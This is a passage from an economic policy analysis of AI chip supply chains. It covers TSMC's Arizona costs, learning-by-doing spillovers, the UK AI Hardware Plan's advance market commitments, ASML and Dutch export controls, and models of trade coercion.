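These figures are reasonably consistent. If the industry spread the upfront cost over ten years and paid no interest, it would need an extra $90–120 billion a year. Running costs bring the total to $135–245 billion a year. Those amounts would equal 35 and 65 percent of sales if the industry sold about $380 billion of chips a year, which is close to actual 2019 sales of a little over $400 billion.

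The chip industry sells across borders, so it has an obvious interest in showing that self-sufficiency is ruinous. But SIA and BCG also used the study to ask for government money for American chip plants. They recommended "minimum viable capacity" in regions that lacked some part of the chain, according to the news report *Global chip supply chain increasingly vulnerable to massive disruption study finds*. Their trillion-dollar estimate is for complete self-sufficiency, which hardly anyone proposes, and it made the subsidies they wanted look modest.

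The estimate is also old. BCG's 2024 figure of roughly $1 trillion for the efficiencies of the integrated chain restated the 2021 study. BCG (2026) expects the biggest American technology companies to invest more than $800 billion in 2026, so $1 trillion is now not much more than a year of their spending. But demand for chips has grown as well (TSMC expects its own revenue to rise by more than 40 percent in 2026), and a duplicate chain would have to be correspondingly bigger. The percentage increase in prices is probably a better guide than the dollar total, though any figure based on 2019 demand is imprecise.

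Software is already starting to split into American and Chinese stacks. According to BCG, most production code written for Nvidia's CUDA software would need rewriting before it could run on Huawei's chips. Apple works with Alibaba on AI in China and with OpenAI elsewhere, so it has to maintain two systems. BCG expects the engineering cost of moving between the two stacks to rise but gives no estimate. It also advises companies on geopolitical risk, so it has some interest in predicting an increase.

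A divided stack can also have benefits. In May 2026 China's leading model, Kimi K2.6, cost $1.71 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process), while America's leading model, GPT-5.5, cost $11.25. Customers with access to both gain from the competition. However, Chinese developers have not yet provided this competition with a separate supply chain. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model to run on Huawei's chips but trained it at least partly on Nvidia chips.

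Duplicate investment is not always wasted. Marciniak compares the AI boom with the late 1990s, when American telecoms companies built competing long-distance networks. Their capital spending rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion by 2002. Many of the companies failed, but their fibre became part of the later internet. AI accelerators would be less useful after a similar bust, because they lose their value within a few years.

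### What a wafer costs in Arizona

Comparing TSMC's plants in Arizona and Taiwan is a more direct test, since the company makes the same chips in both places. Estimates of the extra cost of making them in Arizona range from under 10 percent to several hundred percent, mainly because they measure different things.

The lowest estimate comes from a detailed cost model in TechInsights' *TSMC'S True Cost* (2025), which finds that TSMC pays less than 10 percent more to process a wafer in Arizona than in Taiwan. American workers cost roughly 200 percent more, but labour makes up less than 2 percent of the total in such automated plants, so higher wages add at most about 4 percentage points. Equipment accounts for more than two-thirds of the cost, and it "levels the playing field" between the two sites.

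A reader then pointed out that the same company's model also showed American wafers costing more than twice as much. Hutcheson, in *US/Taiwan cost differences, Trump's Tariff Day impact*, replied that the lower figure comes from comparing two imaginary plants of equal size, built at the same time with identical equipment. The higher one comes from comparing a new American plant with an existing plant in Tainan that has already written off much of its early cost. A government deciding where to put the next plant needs the lower figure, but a new domestic firm competing with TSMC's existing plants faces the higher one.

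TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, told CNBC in July 2026 that a plant costs four to five times as much to build in the United States, TrendForce reported. That is hard to reconcile with TechInsights' March 2025 model, which puts the total cost difference under 10 percent. If the building accounts for 5 percent of the cost of a Taiwanese wafer, quadrupling its cost would by itself make the wafer 15 percent more expensive. Either the building's share is much smaller than 5 percent or the model is too optimistic.

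TSMC's accounts suggest a figure in between. In the second quarter of 2026, the company spent $32.30 on production for every $100 of revenue, a gross margin of 67.7 percent. It says its newer overseas plants reduce the margin by 2 to 3 points in their early stages and by 3 to 4 points later. Patel, Lee and Koch (2025) report in *TSMC Overseas Fabs* that more than 90 percent of the company's capacity is in Taiwan. If the overseas plants make a tenth of TSMC's output by value and charge the same prices, a reduction of 2 to 3 points means their wafers cost about 1.7 to 2 times as much as Taiwanese ones. This estimate is rough, and it includes start-up costs that should fade and plants in Japan that make older chips.

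Scale explains part of the difference. Wccftech's *TSMC US expansion crushes chip margins* points out that if an American plant makes a quarter as many wafers as a Taiwanese one, each wafer carries four times as much of the plant's cost. Location matters too. Patel and colleagues count 189 chip-related companies in Taiwan's Hsinchu Science Park, and a TSMC executive says the company can get anything it needs there within an hour. In Arizona, TSMC buys its gases from an outside supplier, Linde. When Linde's equipment failed in 2025, impure gas reached the plant and TSMC had to scrap wafers worth millions of dollars.

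TSMC has done better in Arizona than many people expected. Its first American venture, set up in Washington state in 1996, took four years to stabilize and even then earned margins 20 to 25 percent below Taiwan's on identical products. Morris Chang, the company's founder, predicted that the new American effort would be "a very expensive exercise in futility". But the first Arizona plant now gets as many good chips from each wafer as its Taiwanese counterparts, according to the City of Phoenix. It helped that TSMC had already spent more than two years perfecting the process in Taiwan.

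Trade restrictions can raise the cost of bringing production home. A plant needs at least two of ASML's newest lithography machines, which cost $500 million each, and Hutcheson calculated that the American tariffs of April 2025 would add $104 million to the price of each machine. He thought that with tariffs on equipment and materials, the extra cost of an American wafer would approach 25 percent.

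### How chipmakers learn, and from whom

The Arizona plant did well partly because it started with Taiwan's experience. Goldberg and colleagues' model is mainly about how much knowledge crosses borders between plants with different owners, which is harder to measure.

They had no direct data on production costs. They had 17,089 survey responses from 2004 to 2019, in which companies that design chips but don't make them reported what they had paid for wafers and in which country. For each country and generation of chip, the economists estimated demand and worked out what production must have cost, given the prices and the amount of competition. They assumed that this cost, *c*, depends on experience, *H*:

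$$c \propto H^{\gamma}, \qquad H = 1 + Y_{\text{own}} + \alpha\,Y_{\text{other}} + \mu\,Y_{\text{abroad}}$$

Here *Y*<sub>own</sub> is the producer's total past output of this generation, *Y*<sub>other</sub> is its total past output of other generations, and *Y*<sub>abroad</sub> is the total past output of this generation by producers in other countries. The weights *α* and *μ* measure how much those other kinds of output add to the producer's experience, relative to *Y*<sub>own</sub>. A negative *γ* means cost falls as experience grows.

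The evidence for cross-border learning comes from the prices of latecomers. Taiwan and Japan were early to make chips with 90-nanometre features, and they charged high prices at first and then cut them quickly. China started later, charged much less from its first sales, and cut its prices slowly. Both the low starting price and the slow decline make sense if China had learned from Taiwan and Japan before it began. A researcher who assumed that producers learn only from their own output would instead conclude from the slow decline that practice hardly matters.

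The estimated cost savings depend heavily on which experience producers are assumed to learn from. If they learn only from their own output of the same generation, each doubling of experience cuts costs by 4.5 percent. The figure rises to 12.4 percent if experience with other generations also counts, and to 22.3 percent if foreign experience counts too.

Low Chinese prices could have other causes. The model accounts for lower wages and for any subsidy that stays constant over time. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot rule out a temporary subsidy to a producer just as it enters the market, but they note that the other latecomers also started with low prices. This makes an explanation specific to China unlikely, although several governments might have subsidised new plants in the same way.

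The full model gives *γ* = −0.36 and *μ* = 0.14, so a producer learns about seven times as much from a wafer of its own as from a foreign one. But foreign producers make many more wafers. For a newcomer that has made 10 units while the rest of the world has made 90, its own output adds 10 to its experience and foreign output adds 12.6. If it lost access to foreign knowledge, its costs would be about 32 percent higher.

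Goldberg and colleagues suspect that knowledge crosses borders through chip designers who order from several countries, equipment makers such as ASML, licences, joint research and engineers who change jobs, though their data cannot distinguish between these routes. Governments and firms can block any of them. The data end in 2019 and exclude memory chips, so the estimates may not hold for the newest AI chips or under much tighter export controls.

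Part of the benefit of an American subsidy goes to foreign plants, which weakens the case for American taxpayers funding it, but American plants also benefit from foreign subsidies. Several countries subsidising at once might therefore make chips cheaper for everyone, though the economists' simulations of such a race were still unfinished in February 2026. A government that subsidises its chipmakers while cutting their foreign ties keeps more of the benefit at home, but its chipmakers can learn less from foreign firms.

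Learning by doing does not by itself justify a subsidy, because a firm that expects to learn will already produce more and charge less at first. Taiwanese producers seem to do this. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that these producers' prices would have been about 9 percent higher if they had ignored the future savings from learning.

### Two small plants or one large one

The same learning rate, which Goldberg and colleagues estimated, can be used to work out what duplication costs. The other figures in this example are invented. A plant makes a million wafers a year, with running costs of $6,000 a wafer and fixed costs of $4 billion a year, so each wafer costs $10,000. Now suppose two countries each build a plant half that size. Each still needs 60 percent of the fixed costs, or $2.4 billion a year, which raises the fixed cost per wafer from $4,000 to $4,800. The plants all start at the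 same time and make only one generation of chip.

If the two plants share nothing they learn, each has half the experience of the large one, and its running costs are 2<sup>0.36</sup>, or 1.28, times as high. With the estimated spillover, each plant has 1.14 units of experience compared with the large plant's 2, and its running costs are 1.22 times as high. If one company owns both plants and shares everything it learns between them, each plant's running costs are the same as the large plant's.

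| Arrangement | Running cost per wafer | Fixed cost per wafer | Total | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One full-size plant | $6,000 | $4,000 | $10,000 | – |
| Two plants, one owner, all knowledge shared | $6,000 | $4,800 | $10,800 | 8% |
| Two plants, separate owners, estimated spillover | $7,300 | $4,800 | $12,100 | 21% |
| Two plants, no contact | $7,700 | $4,800 | $12,500 | 25% |

Most of the extra cost comes from dividing knowledge between plants, and much less from building a second plant. Ordinary knowledge spillovers between two equal rivals offset little of that cost, since spillovers matter most to a small newcomer in a large world industry. Putting the plants under a common owner offsets nearly all of it. This is a good argument for letting foreign companies own plants, but a weaker one for keeping all the plants in one place.

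The table shows what wafers cost to make, not what customers pay. A sole supplier with costs of $10,000 and TSMC's gross margin of about 68 percent would charge around $31,000. Two rivals with costs of $12,100 would charge less if competition pushed their margins below about 61 percent. Makers of memory chips currently earn even higher gross margins than TSMC, and Wei mentioned one company's 86 percent. Advocates of a shared chain tend to count its savings as if customers received them all, but Goldberg and colleagues warn that learning by doing can give the leading firms enough market power to keep part of the gain.

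### What a cut-off would have to cost

These cost estimates also leave out the reason that governments usually give for paying more, which is the risk of losing supply altogether. Extra capacity at home is a kind of insurance. It is worth buying if

$$p \times r \times L > C$$

where *p* is the probability of a cut-off in a given year, *L* is the loss if one happens, *r* is the share of that loss that the extra capacity would prevent, and *C* is its extra cost per year. Dividing *C* by *r* × *L* gives the break-even probability. Below that, the insurance costs more than it saves on average.

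SIA and BCG estimated that if Taiwan made no chips for a year, electronics companies would lose almost $500 billion in revenue. Lost revenue overstates the harm to these companies, because they would also save the cost of the products they didn't make. But the estimate leaves out everyone else who needs chips, such as carmakers and hospitals. Patel and colleagues cite a White House adviser's estimate that the 2021 chip shortage, which lasted months and mostly affected older chips, cost the American economy $240 billion. The table therefore also shows a worldwide loss of ten times that amount, $2.4 trillion, which is an assumption, not a forecast.

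The last two rows cover a much smaller policy, TSMC's overseas plants. A 2.5-point reduction in gross margin costs the company about $4 billion a year at its current revenue. Both rows are based on the assumption that the plants would prevent a tenth of the loss.

| Policy | Extra cost per year | Loss prevented | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficiency in every region, low estimate | $135 billion | $500 billion | 27% |
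| Self-sufficiency in every region, high estimate | $245 billion | $500 billion | 49% |
| Low estimate, larger loss | $135 billion | $2.4 trillion | 6% |
| High estimate, larger loss | $245 billion | $2.4 trillion | 10% |
| TSMC's overseas plants | $4 billion | $50 billion | 8% |
| TSMC's overseas plants, larger loss | $4 billion | $240 billion | 2% |

With the smaller loss, self-sufficiency makes sense only for someone who thinks a cut-off is almost certain within a decade, since a yearly risk of 27 percent amounts to 96 percent over ten years. With the larger loss, a yearly risk of 6 to 10 percent is enough, and some people who worry about a war over Taiwan would accept an estimate that high. TSMC's overseas plants are justified at a much lower risk. With the larger loss, they are worth their cost if the chance of a cut-off in ten years is roughly one in six. The $4 billion leaves out government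 subsidies and any higher prices that American customers pay, so the true threshold is somewhat higher.

The first few plants are probably better value than the table implies. In a shortage, a government could send their chips to the users who would suffer most, so a tenth of the capacity might prevent more than a tenth of the loss. Private firms also have too little reason to pay for this protection, because most of the loss from a cut-off would fall on other people. Goldberg and colleagues accept resilience as a possible reason for subsidies even where learning by doing does not justify them.

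On the other hand, some people in Taiwan regard the world's need for their chips as a "silicon shield" and fear that moving advanced production abroad will weaken it. If they are right, plants in Arizona would make a cut-off in chip supplies more likely, although it would harm Americans less.

The benefit also depends on what else the plants need from abroad. Most of TSMC's raw-material suppliers had not set up in Arizona by late 2025, according to Patel and colleagues, so a blockade of Taiwan could slow the American plants as well. Ownership mainly affects the price of the protection the plants provide. A rule requiring American ownership would have kept out TSMC, whose experience in Taiwan made the Arizona plant work, and the United States would have had to pay more for the same protection.

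## The case for holding a few parts that others cannot replace

A middle-sized country cannot build the whole AI stack. But if it buys everything abroad, it has nothing to withhold when a supplier threatens to cut it off. Some politicians therefore want their country to hold a few parts of the supply chain that others need, buy the rest, and pool efforts with allies. This would cost far less than self-sufficiency, but it gives a country leverage only if the government can find parts that are hard to replace and is free to decide who gets them.

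### Kendall's keystone

Liz Kendall (2026) made the fullest British case for this policy in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech she gave at RUSI in April, three months before she left office as technology secretary. She wanted Britain to keep using the best foreign technology and welcoming foreign investment, but to rely less on others in areas of national importance. She did not want it to build every layer of the stack, as some countries hope to. She said a country needs to be "a keystone in the global tech architecture" to have "true leverage".

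She proposed backing more British AI companies in fields where Britain is already strong, and working more closely with other "middle power" nations. One of her reasons was that five companies now control 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, up from around 60 percent a year earlier.

Kendall's main example of a British strength was chip design. She said the market for AI chips would reach $1 trillion in the early 2030s, and that a 5 percent share would bring Britain $50 billion in revenue. She thought newcomers still had a chance because different AI tasks increasingly need different hardware.

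### The UK AI Hardware Plan

Six weeks later Kendall's department published the UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), which committed money to the approach in the speech. In her foreword, Kendall ruled out trying to "replicate every part of global supply chains". Most of the money is for a new public supercomputer that will combine several kinds of chip. It will join the AI Research Resource, which gives researchers, small companies and public bodies free computing time. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice to organisations that might host the machine, explains how the £750 million for it is divided.

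| Part of the plan | Amount |
|---|---|
| Supercomputer: new inference chips, bought through an advance commitment | £150 million |
| Supercomputer: further specialised chips | £250 million |
| Supercomputer: established vendors' hardware, data centre and related costs | £350 million |
| Research, prototypes and testing | £120 million |
| British Business Bank's investment in a hardware venture fund | up to £150 million |
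| Skills | £80 million |
| Hardware security research | £18 million |

*Inference* means running a trained model to answer requests. The government describes the total of just over £1.1 billion as "public and private" investment, but these public commitments alone reach that sum.

The supercomputer follows Kendall's approach on a small scale. Established vendors will supply a general-purpose core, and newer companies will supply specialised modules around it. The first part should start operating in early 2028 and the rest in 2029–30.

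### How an advance commitment works

An *advance market commitment* is a promise to buy a product that does not exist yet, provided it meets a set standard. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) explain the economics in *Advance Market Commitments*. All three helped design the first large scheme of this kind, which was for vaccines.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a start-up must spend £60 million designing a chip and then £20 million making a batch worth £120 million to a government. Without a contract, the government can wait until the design is finished and then offer £50 million. The start-up would accept, because making the batch would cost only another £20 million, but it would lose £30 million overall. If it expects this, it won't design the chip. Economists call this the *hold-up problem*. The government can solve it by promising, before the design work starts, to pay £100 million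 for a batch that passes a test.

The promise can also separate good designs from bad ones. Let *D* be the cost of the design, *c* the cost of making the batch, *P* the promised price, and *p* the firm's own estimate of its chance of passing. The firm expects to profit if

$$p\,(P - c) > D$$

At a price of £100 million, a firm with an 80 percent chance of success expects to make £4 million and goes ahead, while a firm with a 50 percent chance expects to lose £20 million and does not. Kremer and colleagues think such schemes reduce the need to pick winners because the government does not need to know either firm's chances. Ordinary research grants pay for the attempt whether or not it works.

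The evidence from vaccines is encouraging. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that then killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Firms competed for ten-year contracts that capped the price at $3.50 a dose. A firm that committed to supplying a tenth of the doses needed each year could claim a tenth of the fund. Coverage with the pneumococcal vaccine in poorer countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than coverage with the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. But Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without the commitment.

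This logic applies only partly to chips. Poor countries had few other ways to pay for the vaccine, so its makers depended on a small group of donors. A chip start-up can sell to cloud companies and AI developers worldwide, so it is much harder for one government to dictate terms to it. Its problem is finding the first customer. The UK government argues that many British firms will struggle to get past a prototype without credible early customers and a way to put their hardware into real systems.

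### Who won the contracts

The AI minister first announced the scheme in November 2025. In *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Narayan (2025) promised up to £100 million for chips once companies reached a performance benchmark. The June plan raised this to £150 million and promised a decision by the summer, but the decision did not come until 6 December. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026) names the winners as Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, with contracts totalling £146.8 million. Fractile stacks memory on top of the processor, and Lumai uses light to calculate.

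All three are British companies, but when the plan came out, the business magazine Raconteur reported that it did not require purchases from firms based in the UK, and that several prominent British chip companies have foreign owners. Ministers said only that they wanted British-designed chips in the machine.

Foreign money and factories matter to the winners too. Fractile's $720 million funding round in November included the American investors Founders Fund and Lightspeed as well as two British state funds, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Fractile's $720M Series C and the UK bid for AI inference silicon* (2026). Britain has almost no leading-edge chip manufacturing, so these firms will probably depend on plants abroad. The plan mainly supports one of the five kinds of control, the location of staff and know-how.

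Fractile had no production chip when it raised that money and expects its first shipments in 2027. If the contracts keep the condition in Narayan's letter, taxpayers will pay only for chips that work. But the state has also bought shares in Fractile and OLIX, mostly through its Sovereign AI Fund, so it would share their losses if the designs failed. As both shareholder and customer, it has some reason to be lenient about the benchmark.

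### The plan under the new government

The plan survived the change of government in July 2026, but the department that wrote it did not. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reports that Burnham abandoned the previous government's digital identity scheme in his first week and spread responsibility for technology across Whitehall departments. AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, under its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The unit that screens foreign takeovers moved to the enlarged business department, which later announced the chip contracts.

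On 8 December the Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026) confirmed that the £1.1 billion plan was continuing. The word "delivered" overstates the progress, since the list of achievements includes the chip contracts from two days earlier, for a machine that will not start work until 2028. Other parts of the plan have moved faster. About 700 undergraduates have received bursaries, and a laboratory set up to test new hardware is already running real AI workloads on British machines. The government also raised its extra funding for that laboratory from £20 million to £25 million and announced £9.8 million for a supercomputer at Durham University where companies can show their hardware to customers.

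When discussing the plan, Kendall emphasised leverage, while the new ministers emphasise jobs, "reindustrialisation" and less reliance on overseas technology. A plan could achieve the new ministers' aims without giving Britain a chokepoint.

### What the Netherlands has gained from ASML

ASML is a much better test of Kendall's idea than any of these start-ups, because it already makes something nobody else can. The economic gains for the Netherlands are large. ASML is Europe's most valuable company, according to The Star's *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs* (2026), and it supports a network of Dutch suppliers. But any country with a very successful exporter would enjoy similar gains. Kendall argues that an indispensable firm also gives its country influence over other states, and the history of ASML's exports to China offers less support for that claim.

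The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its EUV machines to Chinese customers, a choice it made under American pressure, according to The Star's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024). In 2023 the government extended licensing to the more advanced deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use an older technology with longer-wavelength light. DutchNews.nl (2023) reported that the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to limit exports after pressure from the Biden administration. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said her own reason was to keep Dutch technology from companies that might "use the technology against us".

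In October 2023 the United States went further without Dutch agreement, restricting two mid-range DUV models, the 1970i and 1980i, on the grounds that they contained some American parts. Members of the Dutch parliament asked what this meant for Dutch sovereignty, and ASML struggled to satisfy two licensing systems.

In September 2024 the Netherlands took over the licensing of those two models. In the Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), the minister responsible, Reinette Klever, said she had made the decision "for reasons of security" and that the country's "unique, leading position" brought responsibilities. Techzine's *Dutch government ‘harmonizes’ ASML restrictions with US* described the change as "Same rules, a different regulator".

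The current dispute is over the MATCH Act, an American bill that would ban exports to China of all immersion DUV chipmaking machines, which print through a thin layer of water to get finer detail. It would also restrict servicing there, according to Bits&Chips' *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*. Allies would have 150 days to align their own rules, as EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026) reported. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in ASML sales is at risk. China provided 33 percent of ASML's revenue in 2025, and the company expected that share to fall to about 20 percent in 2026, according to a parliamentary question that the Dutch government answered.

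The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington in June to present his country's objections to Congress, which he called an exceptional step. "If cooperation becomes cooperation by force, that's undesirable from our point of view," he said. By November his government was calling the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The bill may now slip into 2027 (IO+, 2026, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*). Dutch lobbying may be part of the reason, but bills often stall in Congress for other reasons.

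### Whose leverage is it?

A Chinese chipmaker can get a restricted machine only if ASML wants to sell it, the Netherlands licenses it and the United States does not block it, so any one of the three can stop the sale.

This limits The Hague's leverage, which depends on being able to offer something as well as withhold it. If a Dutch minister wanted China to promise a steady supply of gallium, the minister could threaten to stop more of ASML's exports but could not credibly offer EUV machines in return. Washington has consistently opposed those sales and, as Techzine notes, has far-reaching control over ASML's equipment because the company uses American suppliers.

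In principle the Netherlands could also put pressure on the United States, since Intel and other American chipmakers need ASML's machines. But under a Dutch embargo, ASML would lose some of its best customers and perhaps its supply of American parts, and the Netherlands would start a quarrel with the country it relies on most for defence. The government has lobbied instead, but The Hague Insider's *Inside the Dutch lobby against the MATCH Act* (2026) describes a political battle that "increasingly appears beyond their control".

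The Dutch do have some influence. Under Prime Minister Mark Rutte, they departed from American policy several times, though only on maintenance and repairs in China. Congress also seems to prefer Dutch cooperation to acting alone, judging by the 150 days in the MATCH Act. A country without ASML would have less say over the details, but it would also face much less pressure to join the restrictions.

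On this record, ASML has most of the commercial benefit and the Dutch government has a veto, but the US government has had the most influence over how that veto is used. Dutch ownership of ASML would not change this, because American influence comes from parts and alliances, not from owning shares. Britain would be in much the same position if it held a technology that others could not replace but that contained American parts or software.

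### Choosing the right part

Britain is still trying to create an indispensable firm like the one the Netherlands already has, and governments have a poor reputation for picking firms that will succeed. *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week* responds to this concern with the example of Inmos, a Bristol chip start-up in which the Callaghan government invested £50 million in the 1970s. The speech credits Inmos with starting the local industry that later produced the chip designer Graphcore, and some former Inmos staff helped to build Arm.

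Arm shows that public money can leave a country with skilled people long after the original investment. But it is a single success chosen by a minister, so it is little evidence of how often such investments succeed. It is also weaker evidence that they give a country leverage, because Arm has had a Japanese owner since 2016.

Kendall also compared her approach to British Olympic funding, which concentrated money on the sports with the best chance of medals. But Olympic officials know their events years in advance, while a government buying chips for 2028 has to guess which kinds of computing will matter by then.

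The plan has a reasonable defence against this criticism. The government has spread the first £146.8 million over three companies with different designs. Kendall says it will spend the next £250 million only after seeing which new chips succeed in the market. The government can therefore make early mistakes without committing most of the money to them.

The test could still be wrong. Kremer and colleagues warn that firms lobby over technical specifications to include their own products and exclude their rivals'. They also favored asking poorer countries to pay part of the price of vaccines, because a buyer who has to pay will turn down a product that meets the specification but not the buyer's needs. The users of the British supercomputer will pay nothing, so their willingness to use a new chip will be a weak sign of commercial demand.

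Private customers provide a better test. *Fractile in talks to raise at a $6.5bn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that Fractile had agreed by August to supply the American AI developer Anthropic. But private money also makes it harder to know what the government's purchase adds. Fractile's November funding round alone, at roughly £540 million, was more than three times the value of all three public contracts combined, though it included some state money.

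### A 5 percent share is not a chokepoint

Even if Britain reaches Kendall's target, 5 percent of the AI chip market would give it very little leverage. If the government stopped all those sales, other suppliers would need to make about 5.3 percent more chips to fill the gap. Under the plan's assumption of 30 percent annual growth, the industry grows by that much in a little over two months, so buyers who could switch would face a short delay. In the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which measures market concentration, a single firm with 5 percent of the market contributes 25 points out of a possible 10,000.

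Supporters can reply that a country with a small share of a large market may still supply all of one essential component. For instance, if every large data centre came to need one British company's optical links, Britain would have a chokepoint whatever its share of total chip sales. The plan covers this kind of component, and Oriole Networks, a London company that sends data between chips as light, is testing its equipment with AMD.

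But the advance commitment went to three companies that make chips for inference, where they compete with one another and with much larger suppliers. The plan also supports software that makes chips easier to swap. Callosum, the first company to receive money from the Sovereign AI Fund, helps AI models run on many types of chip, which the new supercomputer also requires. Such software should protect British users if one supplier cuts them off, but if foreign customers adopt it too, they will be able to replace British chips just as easily.

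A 5 percent share would still be worth having for the revenue and jobs, but it would be a mistake to expect bargaining power from it.

### Rivals will try to replace the part

A real chokepoint gives customers who fear losing access a strong reason to develop an alternative. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that the MATCH Act could provoke Chinese retaliation, speed up China's efforts to make its own equipment, and hurt countries that support the restrictions. CSIS expects that a sudden loss of ASML's machines or servicing would reduce output at China's two main memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, and raise memory prices for American cloud companies.

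Supporters can reasonably reply that a chokepoint is worth holding even if it is temporary, because ten years of profits can pay for the research that keeps a firm ahead. They can also point to Kendall's phrase "indispensable partner", which suggests a supplier that seldom makes threats, and customers have less reason to replace a supplier they trust.

The second reply works only if the host country decides when to make threats, and the Netherlands has not been free to do so. ASML's Chinese customers have to plan for decisions made in Washington, and if they replace its machines as a result, the Dutch company will lose the sales.

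### Pooling among middle powers

Because any one country's position is weak, Kendall proposes that countries work together. Under the 2023 restrictions, for example, the Dutch licences might have cost ASML sales without denying China much if Japan had kept selling similar equipment. Middle powers hold several important parts of the stack, including Dutch lithography, Japanese wafers and Korean memory, so together they could credibly threaten more than any of them could alone.

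In that case, however, the United States brought the two countries together. Acting together against American wishes would be much harder, because each country would have to risk its own trade and security to protect a partner's firm, and the one with the most to lose would be tempted to make a separate deal. European allies have made a modest start by joining the Dutch in lobbying against the MATCH Act. Kendall probably did not have this kind of resistance in mind, since she insisted that working with middle powers would not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States.

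Pooling for protection is less demanding for the partners, because they don't have to threaten anyone. Kendall wanted countries to invest jointly in parts of the AI supply chain where they share an advantage, and to work together on security. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests new models for dangerous abilities, already shares its methods with similar bodies abroad. This makes Britain a useful partner, but it cannot later withhold knowledge it has published.

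Joint investment is less developed. Kendall's model was a group of 13 countries that work together on quantum technology, including on investment, and she said Britain should play the same role in AI. The only jointly funded project she gave a figure for was a £6 million quantum project with Germany, less than a hundredth of the budget for the British supercomputer.

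## Why the same forces create leverage and fragmentation: an economic model

Domestic control of a critical technology may both give a country leverage and fragment the supply chain. When one country supplies the whole world with an important input, everyone gets it more cheaply but has more to lose if that country stops selling. Recent economic models of this trade-off help explain why a country can gain by reducing its dependence, why every country can lose when they all do so, and why a dominant supplier might gain by promising to use its power sparingly.

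### Dependence as a source of power

Hirschman (1945) set out the basic idea in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, a study of how Nazi Germany had used trade to gain influence over its neighbours. He argued that trade can give one country power over another even when both enter it freely and both gain. Suppose a large country buys half of a small neighbour's exports, and these make up 1 percent of the large country's imports. Both benefit, but the small country would suffer far more if the trade stopped, so the large one can ask for favours.

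Hirschman thought small countries should avoid trading too much with any one large partner. His index of how concentrated a country's trade was later became the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. He also described a "supply effect", in which a state uses trade to stockpile resources and shifts its purchases to reliable partners. An article on interest.co.nz compares this with today's stockpiling of rare earths and the push for self-sufficiency in semiconductors.

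*Weaponised Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) extended the argument from pairs of countries to networks. Global networks for payments, data and goods tend to develop hubs that handle most of the traffic. A state with legal authority over a hub and suitable domestic institutions can use the hub to gather information (the "panopticon effect") or to shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). The United States and its allies could do both with financial messaging. With the internet, the United States could make companies hand over information, but it had no institutions for requiring them to exclude another country. It can require this of AI chip companies through export licensing.

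### The order of moves

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, turn these ideas into a model of one dominant country and many smaller ones. Their main example is financial services such as payment systems, but the model also applies to other inputs that get better or cheaper as more people use them. Events happen in a fixed order:

1. Every government sets taxes, subsidies and restrictions for its own firms, and cannot change them later.
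2. The dominant country makes each foreign firm a take-it-or-leave-it offer. It can demand money or ask the firm to buy less from other suppliers, and it threatens to cut off any firm that refuses.
3. Production and trade take place.

Governments move first because nobody can build a payment system or a chip industry in the time between a threat and a cut-off, so a country that wants an alternative has to start before it knows whether it will need one.

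### How much the dominant country can demand

A foreign firm accepts the offer if

$$V - T \geq V^{o}$$

Here *V* is the firm's profit with access to the dominant country's input, *T* is what the demands would cost it, and *V*<sup>o</sup> is its *outside option*, the profit it could make if it refused and lost access. Economists call this condition the *participation constraint*. The dominant country can demand at most *V* − *V*<sup>o</sup>, which is the model's measure of that country's power.

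Suppose, with invented figures, that a small country's firms earn $100 million a year using a foreign computing platform. The domestic platform has few users and little software, so the firms would earn only $60 million without the foreign one. The dominant country can then demand up to $40 million by threatening to cut off access. In the model it demands the full amount, so the firms are left with $60 million even though they never lose access.

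The dominant country's government therefore wants a large gap between its own platform and the alternatives, so it gains from making its platform more attractive and the alternatives worse. The small country's government cares only about the value of the outside option, because that is all its firms will keep.

This can give a dominant country a reason to sell its exports cheaply, because low prices discourage other countries from building alternatives. Gallium fits this pattern, since cheap Chinese supplies drove out other producers before China restricted its exports. But ordinary competition could have had the same effect, so this does not show that China planned it.

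### Why economies of scale increase power

An industry has economies of scale when its product becomes cheaper or better as people make or use more of it. Chip plants have them because engineers learn from practice, and computing platforms have them because developers write more software for platforms with more users.

These economies raise *V*, because a platform that serves the whole world is better than one that serves a single country, which is the usual argument for trade. But they also lower *V*<sup>o</sup>, because the domestic platform loses users and falls behind. Suppose the domestic platform would let firms earn $80 million if everyone in the country used it. Then $20 million of the $40 million that the dominant country can demand reflects the foreign platform's real advantage, and the other $20 million exists only because the domestic platform has lost users.

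Individual firms will not solve this problem. Each firm that switches to the foreign platform makes the domestic one slightly less useful to the firms still using it, but has no reason to take their loss into account. The model's main justification for government intervention is that a government does have a reason to consider that loss.

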